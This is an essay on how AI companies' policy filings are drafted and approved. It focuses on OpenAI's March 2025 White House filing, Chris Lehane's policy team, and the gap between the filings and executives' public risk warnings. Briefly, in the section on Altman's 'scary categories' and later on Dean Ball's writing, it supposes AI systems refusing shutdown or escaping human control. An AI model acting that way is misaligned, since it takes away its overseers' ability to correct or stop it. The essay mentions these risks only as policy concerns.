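# Who writes AI companies' policy filings: government affairs teams and research leaders

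## What a consultation filing is and how a company produces one

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like other large firms, they send governments written advice on laws and policies that would affect them. A consultation filing is a company's written response to a government's request for views. The government affairs team, which deals with legislators and officials, normally writes it. OpenAI calls this team Global Affairs. The people who know most about what the models can do work elsewhere in the company. They are the research leaders (the chief scientist, the chief research officer and the heads of research and safety teams) and the safety staff, who study the models' risks and try to reduce them.

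Leaders of these companies have warned in public that AI could cause a catastrophe. In their filings, the same companies often write much less about this risk, or ask governments to do much less about it. This difference is a statement-filing gap, and how to interpret it depends largely on who drafted the filing, who approved it and who knew what it left out.

### OpenAI's filing of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. The request appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). OpenAI submitted a fifteen-page response on 13 March under the name of Chris Lehane, a political strategist and its vice president of global affairs.

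Lehane (2025) made five groups of proposals. In the first, AI companies would cooperate with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single "front door" that the Commerce Department would oversee. In exchange, they would get liability protection and relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. As an example of the laws he had in mind, he gave SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from large models that the governor had vetoed in 2024. He conceded in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress. The other proposals concerned wider exports of American AI to friendly countries, the freedom to train models on copyrighted works, public help with power and finance for data centres, and faster government purchasing of AI.

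Lehane wrote a few lines about severe risk. He proposed that the government give companies tools and classified intelligence to guard against "national security risks that are exacerbated by frontier models", such as cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Most of the other dangers in the document come from China: manipulated Chinese models in critical infrastructure, stolen technology and smuggled chips. Lehane wrote that the American industry was approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of work. He did not mention the possibility of people losing control of it, nor did he mention superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person.

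Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed three "scary categories" of AI risk at a Federal Reserve banking conference on 22 July 2025 (*Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). First, an adversary of the United States might get superintelligence first and use it to design a bioweapon or bring down the power grid. Second, an AI might refuse to let people turn it off, which worried him less but would be "a very grave concern if it came to pass". Third, society might gradually hand its decisions to systems it no longer understands. He complained that "the world is not taking us seriously" about the models' growing biological and cyber abilities. Two years earlier, he had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that sets "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported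 the statement, with his name, on 30 May 2023.

Altman's first category overlaps with Lehane's few lines, since both concern hostile use of AI, though Altman described it on a far larger scale. The filing doesn't address the other two categories. Timing also complicates the comparison. Altman spoke four months after Lehane wrote, and only because an audience member asked what kept him up at night. His public tone had been mild in the month before the filing. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) covers a 9 February essay in which he promised to spread the benefits of AI to everyone, and The Decoder quoted a passage where he allowed for some unpopular safety limits but favoured "trending more towards individual empowerment". An employee guided by the chief executive's latest essay might well have drafted something like Lehane's document.

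The White House's notice left room for warnings about extinction, because it listed "risks, regulation and governance" among suitable topics. But it also made plain that the administration wanted American "AI dominance" and fewer burdens on industry, so such a warning was likely to get a cool reception. In its response to the same notice, Anthropic warned that new models were getting closer to being able to help people make biological or cyber weapons, according to a comparison of responses in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy. Anthropic also asked the government to keep its AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and to give the institute statutory powers.

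### What governments must do with the answers

Agencies publish requests for information (RFIs) to collect ideas, often before any proposal exists, and an RFI commits the agency to very little. In the February notice, the National Science Foundation promised only to take comments "into consideration" and required respondents to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution.

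About 10,000 comments came in, some 755 of them from organisations, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025, the day after Altman's appearance at the Federal Reserve conference. The plan, which has no force of law, included common requests for energy infrastructure and workforce training but omitted copyright and guardrails on high-risk uses. Under the plan, federal agencies are to consider a state's AI rules when they award discretionary funding, which partly meets what OpenAI, Google and others had wanted. OpenAI's filing did not necessarily influence this. The White House had already backed an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws, and the plan does not attribute its contents, so they cannot be traced to particular filings.

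A comment on a proposed rule carries more weight. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency has to consider the comments it receives and explain the basis of its final rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. British departments fall somewhere between the two. Courts expect them to consider responses conscientiously, and government guidance asks them to publish a reply, normally within twelve weeks. The European Commission's guidelines commit it to publishing a summary of the contributions to its public consultations, but it doesn't have to answer individual respondents.

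Companies also write to legislators. A congressional committee prints written testimony in its hearing record and may send the witness further questions. A letter on a bill creates no duty, but it can matter more than the other documents because it usually takes a side and arrives when a vote is near. Neither testimony nor a letter is strictly a consultation filing unless the legislature invited it, but the same staff tend to write all of these documents.

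These differences affect what a company writes. When an agency must answer objections, a company has a reason to send evidence, even if that evidence is awkward for the company. OSTP didn't have to answer objections, and the fifteen-page limit meant that each paragraph on the dangers of AI would have displaced one on something OpenAI wanted.

### From first draft to signature

A filing usually goes through drafting, technical review, legal review, communications review, sign-off and signature, in that order. Large firms differ in the details, and short filings skip steps.

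Someone in government affairs writes the first draft, or hires a law firm or consultancy to do it. They usually work from existing material. Lehane stated that OpenAI's proposals came from its *Economic Blueprint*, a January 2025 policy paper, except for the copyright section, which updated the paper. The public had 37 days between the notice and the deadline, which is little time to settle a company's position on catastrophic risk from scratch. If the filing left out severe risk, the company may have decided to omit it, or failed to consider it, months earlier while writing a different document.

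The draft then goes to people who can check the technical claims. Their review can range from an engineer correcting a figure to a chief scientist insisting on a new section. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), official advice on the federal lobbying law, makes a useful distinction, although it applies to members of lobbying coalitions rather than departments of a company. It treats answering an occasional request for technical expertise as a passive role, and setting priorities among issues or designing the strategy as active participation. OpenAI's filing contains technical material, such as the claim that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into it. A researcher may have supplied that claim for the filing, or the drafters may have taken it from something OpenAI had already written. Its presence is not evidence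 that research leaders or safety staff saw the lines on severe risk.

Lawyers read for statements that could hurt the company in court or with a regulator. In March 2025 OpenAI was defending several copyright suits, so its lawyers would have needed to review its claim that its models learn patterns and do not reproduce works for the public. Lawyers also have reason to be wary of strong language about danger, since a plaintiff can quote a company's written warning about its own product. This caution would leave less about risk in a filing, even if nobody meant to mislead a government.

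Communications staff look at tone and timing. Somebody fitted the language of this filing to its readers, since it opens with a line from President Trump's executive order on AI and repeats the word "freedom" throughout. This is normal practice in public affairs.

Finally, a senior person approves the document, probably the head of policy or the general counsel if the filing is routine. If the company is asking the federal government to override state law, the chief executive might expect to see the filing. In its notice, the government asked each institution for a single response. OpenAI's researchers could write to OSTP as private individuals, but any disagreement between them and Global Affairs had to be resolved or left out before the company sent its document.

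For OpenAI's March filing, only the last of these steps is on the public record. OpenAI has not published a draft, a list of reviewers or the name of whoever approved the filing, and neither have Anthropic or Google for their responses to the same request. OpenAI's filing doesn't show whether technical reviewers could block it or only comment on it, or whether Altman read it. It cites his writing on the coming "Intelligence Age", but that essay is public, so the citation doesn't show that he was involved.

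### What a signature and a lobbying report leave out

Lehane's name on the filing proves that an officer of OpenAI took responsibility for it and that it was the company's position rather than a leak or a personal view, but it does not prove that he wrote it. The notice called for the name of the person or organisation filing the comment and had no field for authors or approvers. It also included a sentence for every respondent to copy, "This document is approved for public dissemination", which does not identify who gave the approval. A chief scientist's signature would have the same limits, since executives routinely sign what others draft.

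Congress designed US lobbying disclosures to show who contacts officials, on which subjects and at what cost, not who wrote a filing. Most consultation filings are exempt anyway. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, as reproduced on the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* page, a "lobbying contact" does not include testimony to a committee, a written comment in a public proceeding, or a reply to a Federal Register notice sent to the official named in the notice. OpenAI sent its reply to that official. A private letter to a member of Congress about a federal bill would ordinarily count as a lobbying contact.

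Under U.S. House of Representatives guidance, an exempt document still counts as lobbying activity if it supports other contacts that are not exempt. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025. That total may therefore include some of the work on the March filing, but it is not broken down by document.

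Companies have to name only their lobbyists, whom the law defines as people who make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time for a client on lobbying over three months. The official guidance gives the example of a research assistant at a defence contractor who prepares talking points for the chief executive's meeting with a Pentagon official. The company must count the cost of both people's time, but it doesn't have to name either of them as a lobbyist.

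OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, shows how little this yields. It lists $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists, not including Lehane. It describes specific issues in a few words each, such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright". OpenAI (2025) sent OSTP another response that quarter, to a later request, but the report doesn't list it, nor does the law require it to. If a safety researcher spent a week on either filing, that time would at most be included in the rounded expense total.

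Given the limited record, either of two explanations could account for the gap between public statements and filings. The first is divided authority, where different groups inside the company control the statements and the filings, and nobody reconciles them. On this view, Altman says what he believes about the risks, Global Affairs writes what it thinks officials will act on, and the difference is an unintended result of how the company is organised. The second is two-track messaging, where the same leaders knowingly approve different messages for different audiences. If so, OpenAI's leaders knew what the March filing left out and sent it because they wanted the government to read that version.

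## Who runs the policy teams and who signs the filings

The claims about divided authority and two-track messaging concern particular people, so it matters who holds the policy posts, where they learned the work and whom they answer to. The most evidence is available for OpenAI. Chris Lehane signed both filings the company sent in 2025 to OSTP, the White House science office, and journalists have written about him at length.

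### The names on the documents

When Lehane (2025) answered another OSTP request on 27 October 2025, he had risen from vice president to chief global affairs officer. It is harder to tell who signed OpenAI's older filings. The web version of OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), a reply to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in the Commerce Department, has no individual's name on it. OpenAI (2024) introduced a later comment to the NTIA, about models with widely available weights, only as a submission by OpenAI. A company can drop a cover letter when it posts a comment on its website, so a missing name there doesn't show that nobody signed.

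Sarah Heck heads public policy at Anthropic. According to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, she came from the payments company Stripe and had earlier worked on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at President Obama's National Security Council. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has also long spoken for the company on policy. It is unclear how he and Heck divide responsibility for filings.

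| Company | Filings and the name on each | Head of policy | Background | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2023, to NTIA: no person named on the web version. March 2025, to OSTP: Chris Lehane, Vice President, Global Affairs. October 2025, to OSTP: Chris Lehane, Chief Global Affairs Officer | Chris Lehane | Clinton White House, election campaigns, Airbnb, crypto industry | Not established |
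| Anthropic | Not researched | Sarah Heck | National Security Council, Stripe | Not researched |
| Google and Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

"Not established" means the available reporting on Lehane doesn't settle the point. "Not researched" applies to whether DeepMind's staff or Google's policy office signs for Google, and it implies nothing about how forthcoming a company has been. The discussion below of how a policy chief's background matters is therefore almost entirely about OpenAI.

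### OpenAI under Anna Makanju

Before Lehane, Anna Makanju ran OpenAI's policy work. Lapowsky writes in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile of Lehane for the AI policy publication Transformer, that Makanju had served in the Obama administration and been an executive at Meta. After ChatGPT launched, Makanju led OpenAI's effort to educate and charm policymakers. In May 2023 she sat behind Altman at a Senate hearing where he proposed that the government license companies developing large language models. He has since retreated from that position.

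OpenAI put the same idea in writing a month later, in its comment to NTIA. It supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models because they might seriously endanger public safety. Licenses could require developers to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. The government could also license the companies that supply the computing power. OpenAI also wrote that the risks would grow as models improved, particularly if a malicious person directed a model or if the model was "not properly aligned with human values". Lehane left this last risk, danger from the system itself, out of the March 2025 filing.

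In the early summer of 2023, Altman's statements to senators closely matched OpenAI's comment to an agency on licensing. Makanju headed the policy team at the time, but the published comment doesn't show whether she, a lawyer or a researcher drafted it.

Two former officials who dealt with her in government, both speaking anonymously, remember her warmly. One, from the Biden administration, told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who cared about AI safety, though he had not worked directly with Lehane and so could not compare the two. The other, from the Obama administration, said that she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as a constructive player. That remark suggests that the openness of 2023 was also politically useful. Senators liked hearing a technology executive ask for regulation, and a filing that repeated the request helped OpenAI's reputation whether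 or not its authors expected Congress to act.

### Lehane's career and promotion

Lehane came from politics. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group openly hostile to him, gives the fullest list of his earlier jobs in its profile *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He became a press secretary to Vice President Al Gore in 1994 and was a special assistant counsel in the Clinton White House. There he and his partner Mark Fabiani coordinated the response to Whitewater, the scandal over a property investment by the Clintons. They gave reporters so many documents that it was hard to condense them into a damaging story. Lehane was later a deputy manager of Gore's presidential campaign, and in 2001 he and Fabiani opened a consultancy that specialised in damage control.

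Chris Lehane moved to the technology industry in 2015. According to a short biography, Fox News' *Chris Lehane*, he led policy and communications at Airbnb until 2021. When San Francisco voted on Proposition F, a measure that threatened Airbnb's business there, he organised the company's hosts and customers against it and lobbied the city's politicians. He then became chief strategy officer at Haun Ventures, which invests in cryptocurrency companies, and joined the board of the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2024. He also set up Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. In October 2024, Semafor's *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election* described him as having worked for some of the technology industry's most prominent founders over two decades.

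Lehane had already advised Altman as a consultant in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman as chief executive. According to Lapowsky, Lehane joined the staff in early 2024 as vice president of public works. That August he became vice president of global policy, and Reuters' *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports* (2024) noted that he was part of the executive team. The Revolving Door Project dates his start at OpenAI to August, apparently counting from the promotion.

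A former employee told Lapowsky anonymously that OpenAI moved Makanju against her will into a less prominent job. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel, but at the time of the change it had presented the move as part of a reorganisation for growth. According to TechStory, OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said Makanju was becoming vice president of global impact after three years as vice president of global affairs, and would still work with Lehane on policy and remain a key contact for governments.

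The accounts disagree about whether Makanju wanted to go. Either way, OpenAI's leaders replaced a former official and corporate executive with Lehane, a specialist in campaigns and crises, as the company faced growing scrutiny. They were deciding what sort of person should run policy, and they knew his record, but that doesn't show that they wanted to tell governments less about risk. OpenAI's political stance had also begun to harden before his promotion. The company told Lapowsky that it opposed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, before Lehane officially took over policy.

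### The policy staff OpenAI hired in 2026

OpenAI's team grew under Lehane. The Revolving Door Project puts the company's federal lobbying spending at just under $1.8 million in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025.

Ann O'Leary joined OpenAI in January 2026 as vice president of global policy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) describes her as a former chief of staff to California governor Gavin Newsom and a leading policy adviser to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. She was also a partner-level lawyer at Jenner & Block, where she helped lead the practice on government controversies and policy litigation. The firm's notice, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), also lists jobs in the White House, in Congress and at San Francisco's City Hall, and calls the OpenAI post newly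 created. Lehane had held the same title in 2024, so "newly created" presumably refers to having a separate head of policy beneath or beside a chief global affairs officer with wider duties.

Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI added three people to work on state policy in September 2026. Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, had been chief of staff at Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and led Amazon's policy work in New York. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's minority leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House and then for Meta. Thomas MacLellan took over state cyber defence policy after more than twenty years in the field at security companies and the National Governors Association. Their work is part of a strategy Lehane calls "reverse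 federalism", in which a few large states pass similar AI laws and so create a national standard without Congress.

OpenAI has recruited from the national security world too. In November 2026 it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, would advise it on the use of AI for national and cyber security. The company also has regional policy staff abroad. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based APAC policy head leaving job after 6 months, source says* (2026) reported in October, citing one unnamed source, that Sanghyun Lee, who dealt with governments from India to Australia, was leaving after six months.

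Most of these people have worked in government, and several have also lobbied for large technology companies. Fewer have worked on political campaigns. Lehane has done so extensively, in communications and opposition research, while O'Leary was a policy adviser. Driscoll and MacLellan seem valuable to the company for their knowledge of security. None of these hires has a background in studying AI models.

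Dean Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026 as head of strategic futures, with a new team working on what the company calls frontier AI policy. He had written about technology policy at think tanks, and Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. Ball writes in *Biography* that, as a White House official at OSTP, he was the primary staff drafter of the AI Action Plan. OpenAI had tried to influence that plan with proposals it submitted in March 2025, and Ball joined the company a year after the plan came out.

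### Who answers to whom

Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that his team would report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so he doesn't work for Lehane. The team's subjects include catastrophic risk, the labour market and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. It covers both proposals for legislation and governance inside the company. Ball expected to work with technical staff, lawyers, the executives, the Preparedness team (which assesses severe risks from OpenAI's models), and policy staff from Global Affairs and National Security.

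Ball's team and Lehane's team at OpenAI could now both reasonably answer a government's questions about severe risks, such as loss of control over AI. It is not public which team would draft the reply or whose view would prevail. This arrangement is too recent to explain the 2025 filings, but it shows that by mid-2026 OpenAI's leaders thought frontier risk needed its own policy staff outside the Global Affairs hierarchy.

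It also allows for disagreement. Ball wrote that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter in advance, and that he could publicly depart from the company's positions, except on matters such as litigation and unreleased products. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) wrote that posts on the team's official blog would likewise give their writers' views and not OpenAI's. In the same post he called the concentration of power the largest long-run danger from AI, and said it was reasonable to worry about superintelligent systems "untethered" from human control. A reader who compared the post with an OpenAI filing might well find a gap, but OpenAI has told readers in advance that the two kinds of document may differ, so it would be hard to call the difference deceptive.

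OpenAI's communications team has had three heads in a year. Hannah Wong was chief communications officer until January 2026, and Lehane then ran her team for ten months while keeping his own job, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. In November, OpenAI announced that Jill Hazelbaker would take over in early December as chief corporate affairs officer, reporting to the company's president, Greg Brockman. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that her job covers reputation, brand, social media and partnerships as well as communications, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*. She led both policy and communications at Uber earlier in her career, but OpenAI has not put her in charge of policy.

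When Lehane signed his letters to OSTP in 2025, someone else ran communications, so OpenAI's public statements and filings could have differed because the policy and communications departments didn't coordinate. That explanation is weaker for most of 2026, when both departments reported to Lehane, but it still applies to remarks that Altman or a researcher made without consulting either department.

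It is unclear whom Lehane reports to, and his membership of the executive team is consistent with reporting to either Kwon or Altman. If he reports to Kwon, then Kwon oversees both Lehane's filings and Ball's work on catastrophic risk, and could reconcile them. If he reports directly to Altman, only Altman, the chief executive, could reconcile them, and the filings don't match Altman's public warnings.

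### What a campaign background might change

People draft filings according to their professional training. A lawyer will ask whether the company could defend a sentence in court, and a researcher will ask whether the evidence supports it. A former official will tend to ask what the agency has the power to do. Someone trained in campaigns is more likely to start with what the audience already wants, which few points it will remember and whom it regards as the opponent. A warning about losing control of AI does badly by that last standard, because it gives officials nothing easy to announce and critics can quote it against the company.

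Lehane's filings resemble campaign material in some ways. On the first page of the March 2025 letter, Lehane cited surveys in which more than seven in ten parents thought today's children would end up worse off financially than their parents, and nine in ten thought it important that their children learn to use AI for future jobs. Such polling is common in campaign memos and gives a science office little information about AI. Some of the proposals have slogan-like titles, such as the "freedom to learn" for training on copyrighted material. Lehane presents the Chinese Communist Party as the opponent throughout.

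The October letter centres on an "electron gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, named four states where OpenAI was planning data centres, and promised work for electricians, plumbers and ironworkers. In the last of his four main recommendations, he discussed advanced AI systems in terms of national security and getting federal agencies to use them.

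All of this is weak evidence that a campaigner's background explains why the March letter covered hostile uses of AI and left out danger from the system itself, though it fits the idea that he shaped the filings. The 2023 comment answered a Biden administration agency that had asked how to hold AI developers accountable, while the 2025 letters went to a Trump administration office that wanted American dominance. Any competent drafter would have changed the emphasis, and Altman had given up on licensing. A fairer test would compare what OpenAI sent to Biden's agencies before August 2024 with what it sent them between then and January 2025, because the administration was the same. Comparing an early and a late draft of one filing would be better still.

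Anthropic's example doesn't settle the matter either. Heck's known experience is in diplomacy and business, and Anthropic's reply to the same OSTP request warned about biological and cyber weapons. But the company built its reputation on such warnings and would probably have included them whoever ran the policy team.

Lehane's admirers and critics agree that he is good at his job. Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Lapowsky that crypto had been close to extinction in the United States until he helped change Washington's stance, and called him a "guerilla warrior". Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that Lehane truly cares about children and families. Steyer is not a neutral source, since he has known Lehane for years and was OpenAI's partner in a California ballot initiative. An unnamed friend and former colleague said that Lehane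 fights hard only for causes that match his values.

The same friend said Lehane is never the one to propose, "Let's figure out what they want to hear and just tell them that." According to the friend, Lehane opposes regulation openly because he thinks it is bad for the country. If so, the filings frankly express what Lehane believes, and the gap exists because Altman believes something else, or says he does. That would be evidence for divided authority. The Whitewater episode partly fits this account, since Lehane's method there was to release too much rather than hold things back.

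Critics think Lehane applies the methods of a political fight to questions that need candour. Some OpenAI employees were shocked in October 2024 by a *New Yorker* profile of his work for the crypto industry, according to a former colleague of theirs. Jay Edelson, a lawyer suing OpenAI over a teenager's suicide, thought the company's demands for documents resembled opposition research, the search for damaging facts about an opponent. But Edelson conceded that he had no evidence of Lehane's involvement, and OpenAI denied it. Critics also point to Leading the Future, a super PAC formed with Lehane's input to oppose state regulation of AI.

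Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, many of them anonymously, and discloses that Transformer's publisher has received money from the Future of Life Institute, which also funds one of OpenAI's opponents. Even so, nobody in her article describes Lehane cutting a warning from a filing or overruling a researcher about one. The complaints about him concern lawsuits, elections and fights over bills, which make it easier to believe that he would drop an inconvenient paragraph but are not evidence that he did.

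The best sign that Lehane adjusts his message to his readers is a personal essay he wrote in late 2026 for people considering a run for president. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, compared the moment to 1932 and called for a new social contract, with priorities ranging from protection for workers to AI safety. *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США*, a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), relays comments to TechCrunch by Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry. She saw a marked shift from OpenAI's agenda of the year before, which had stressed speed, lighter regulation and infrastructure. Lehane still argued like a campaigner. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, quotes his warning that supporting a data centre moratorium could prove as damaging as the 2002 vote for the Iraq war.

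OpenAI's message changed while Lehane remained its policy chief, which counts against any simple link between his background and what the company tells governments. The change fits better with a habit of following the audience. Lehane had told Axios earlier in the year that politicians claim to lead but usually follow voters, and move fast once they see where opinion lies. But twenty months is a long time in AI, and he may have changed his mind.

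Bourgeois gave Lapowsky a more flattering account of how Lehane works. She said he believes OpenAI must offer solutions as well as point out problems. That could explain why a filing would omit a danger for which the company had no remedy, but it is a less convincing explanation for omitting dangers for which OpenAI had already proposed one. In a June 2023 document, the company warned that poor alignment with human values could worsen the risks from more capable models, and it supported licences that might require risk assessments and tighter security.

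## The case that authority inside the companies is divided

In June 2023 OpenAI warned one federal agency about models that fail to follow human values, and in March 2025 it left that danger out of its letter to another. According to the divided authority explanation, this difference need not mean that OpenAI changed its mind, because a company with thousands of employees doesn't have a single view. The idea comes from the study of governments, which also contradict themselves.

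### Allison's three models

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) uses the episode to compare three ways of explaining what a government does.

Allison thought that nearly everyone relied on the rational policy model, usually without noticing. An analyst using this model treats a nation as a single person and explains an act by finding the goal it served best, assuming that the nation wanted that result.

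In the organisational process model, a government is a loose collection of departments, each with its own duties, information and routines. Leaders can disturb these routines but can't closely control them. The analyst therefore finds the department that produced the act and asks what it was doing the day before. In the bureaucratic politics model, the analyst looks instead at the people who run the departments. These people disagree about what is best, each has some power, and they bargain, so the result may be something none of them intended.

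Allison compared the problem to watching a chess game on a screen that shows the moves but not who makes them. An observer would naturally assume at first that one player was following a plan, but after several games might suspect that independent groups were each moving their own pieces by a fixed routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over each move. One clue would be a rook move that lost its side a knight for no comparable gain but made the rook more important.

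The example closest to a company filing is the air strike that Kennedy did not order. The decision was his, but the Air Force determined which options he had. He and most of his advisers at first favoured a small, "surgical" attack on the missile sites. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Castro and drew up a far larger operation, with as many as 500 sorties. The Air Force general told Kennedy that he could not promise more than 90 percent effectiveness from a surgical strike, and Kennedy stayed with the blockade. A week later civilian experts found that the missiles the Air Force had classed as "mobile" would take six days to move and reassemble, and the surgical strike became an option again.

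Allison also discussed Pearl Harbor, where the American fleet stayed in port in December 1941 despite repeated warnings. He wrote that an analyst who treats the government as a single mind has to explain this by "confusion or conspiracy". His own explanation was that the Navy did the same thing on 7 December as it had done the day before.

### The models applied to OpenAI's March 2025 filing

An analyst using the rational policy model would start from what OpenAI wanted, including relief from state AI laws. The analyst would say OpenAI didn't include a paragraph on losing control of AI because it would have made that relief harder to get. This explanation is two-track messaging or something close to it, and it fits the document well.

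In the organisational account, the White House's notice goes to Global Affairs because that team handles requests from Washington. The drafters are short of time, so they start from the *Economic Blueprint* and keep most of its proposals. Researchers check a figure or two, if anyone asks them. Altman, if he sees the filing at all, sees a finished document with a deadline, and like Kennedy he chooses among the options in front of him. Nobody deletes a warning about loss of control, because the draft never contained one. The deadline and the reuse of the *Blueprint* are on record, and the rest is inferred from the model.

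In the bureaucratic politics version, the head of a safety team asks for a section on loss of control. Global Affairs objects that the White House will ignore it and that the fifteen pages are full. A lawyer worries about how a plaintiff would use it. They settle on a few lines about cyber attacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The safety team thinks these lines are true, the lawyer can defend them, and White House officials will welcome them because the danger comes from an enemy. The filing does contain lines like these, and a compromise could have produced them, but there is no evidence that such a negotiation took place.

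All three accounts fit, which makes it hard to choose between them. A lecturer whose notes on Allison appear on MIT OpenCourseWare observed that any outcome could be a bargain among rational people, and that even an outcome that suits the goal badly does not require an organisational explanation. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, argues that the new edition failed to explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unresolved.

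The analogy with government is also weaker because a chief executive has much more control over careers than a president does. The presidents Allison describes were weak partly because they controlled few of the rewards and punishments that mattered to officials. Kennedy could not easily have replaced the Navy's leaders the way OpenAI's leaders moved Anna Makanju out of the top policy job in 2024 and gave it to Lehane.

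### Brunsson's organised hypocrisy

In Allison's organisational model, departments contradict each other as a side effect of doing their jobs. Nils Brunsson, who studied Swedish local governments, thought such contradictions could be useful. In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) noted that an organisation needs support from outsiders, who often want incompatible things. It can offer them talk, decisions and products. Because talk is easier to vary than products, an organisation can talk to suit one group, decide to suit another and act to suit a third. Brunsson called this hypocrisy, more as a description than an accusation.

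One of his cases was a city that could afford only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked a school first among 44 projects and promised to build it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked it next to last. The city had voiced support for many projects in less than a year, but over the following year it carried out only one from its lists and budget, a new town hall.

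Brunsson added that none of this requires any individual to be inconsistent. It is enough for departments to be partly independent and to handle different kinds of output. This point matters most for divided authority because it means an organisation can be hypocritical even when everyone in it is sincere.

Applied to a frontier developer, the theory starts with audiences that want different things. The researchers it hopes to hire and much of the public expect it to be candid about danger. The White House in 2025 wanted American dominance and fewer burdens on industry. Investors want the company to keep building. The company then gives each audience its own department or spokesman. Safety staff publish tests of the models, Global Affairs answers the government, and the chief executive speaks at conferences. All of them may believe what they write and say. On this theory, nobody compares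 their statements, because making them agree would disappoint one of the audiences. In Brunsson's terms, a filing is both talk, because it consists of words for outsiders, and a decision, because it records what the company will ask for.

The theory explains why a gap that began innocently might last for years. Brunsson later developed the idea that conflict between ideology and action can help an organisation survive in a book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989). But the theory supports divided authority less than it first seems to, because the same politicians both promised the school and demoted it. Some politicians there also voted for decisions in the city's government and against them in the council, because they thought the council was the place to display conflict. Brunsson also allowed that an organisation may actively seek a mismatch between what it decides and what it does.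 An executive who signed a warning about extinction and later approved a filing that he knew left it out would fit the theory while practising two-track messaging.

### The fight over SB 1047

Allison and Brunsson show that a company could contradict itself without anyone planning it. The best evidence that people at OpenAI actually had conflicting aims comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

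State senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents to the state. The attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or a cyber attack that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill was milder in one respect than the regime Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023, because it would not have required developers to get a licence.

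OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should make such rules. OpenAI then pressed Newsom for a veto. Lapowsky cites reports that the company put an expansion of its San Francisco offices on hold in the meantime. OpenAI declined to comment on the offices.

This surprised some longtime employees, who thought the bill a fairly light measure, according to a former colleague of theirs who spoke to Lapowsky anonymously. In early September a group of them signed an open letter to Newsom in support of it. Kwon sent the staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to. The former employee nevertheless saw in the episode a growing divide between the researchers and the policy team. "The policy apparatus had gone too far off leash," the former employee said, and was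 attacking bills "that people actually supported". The same person thought Lehane's growing influence had helped persuade some safety-focused staff to leave. (Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left that October, gave limits on publishing as a reason.)

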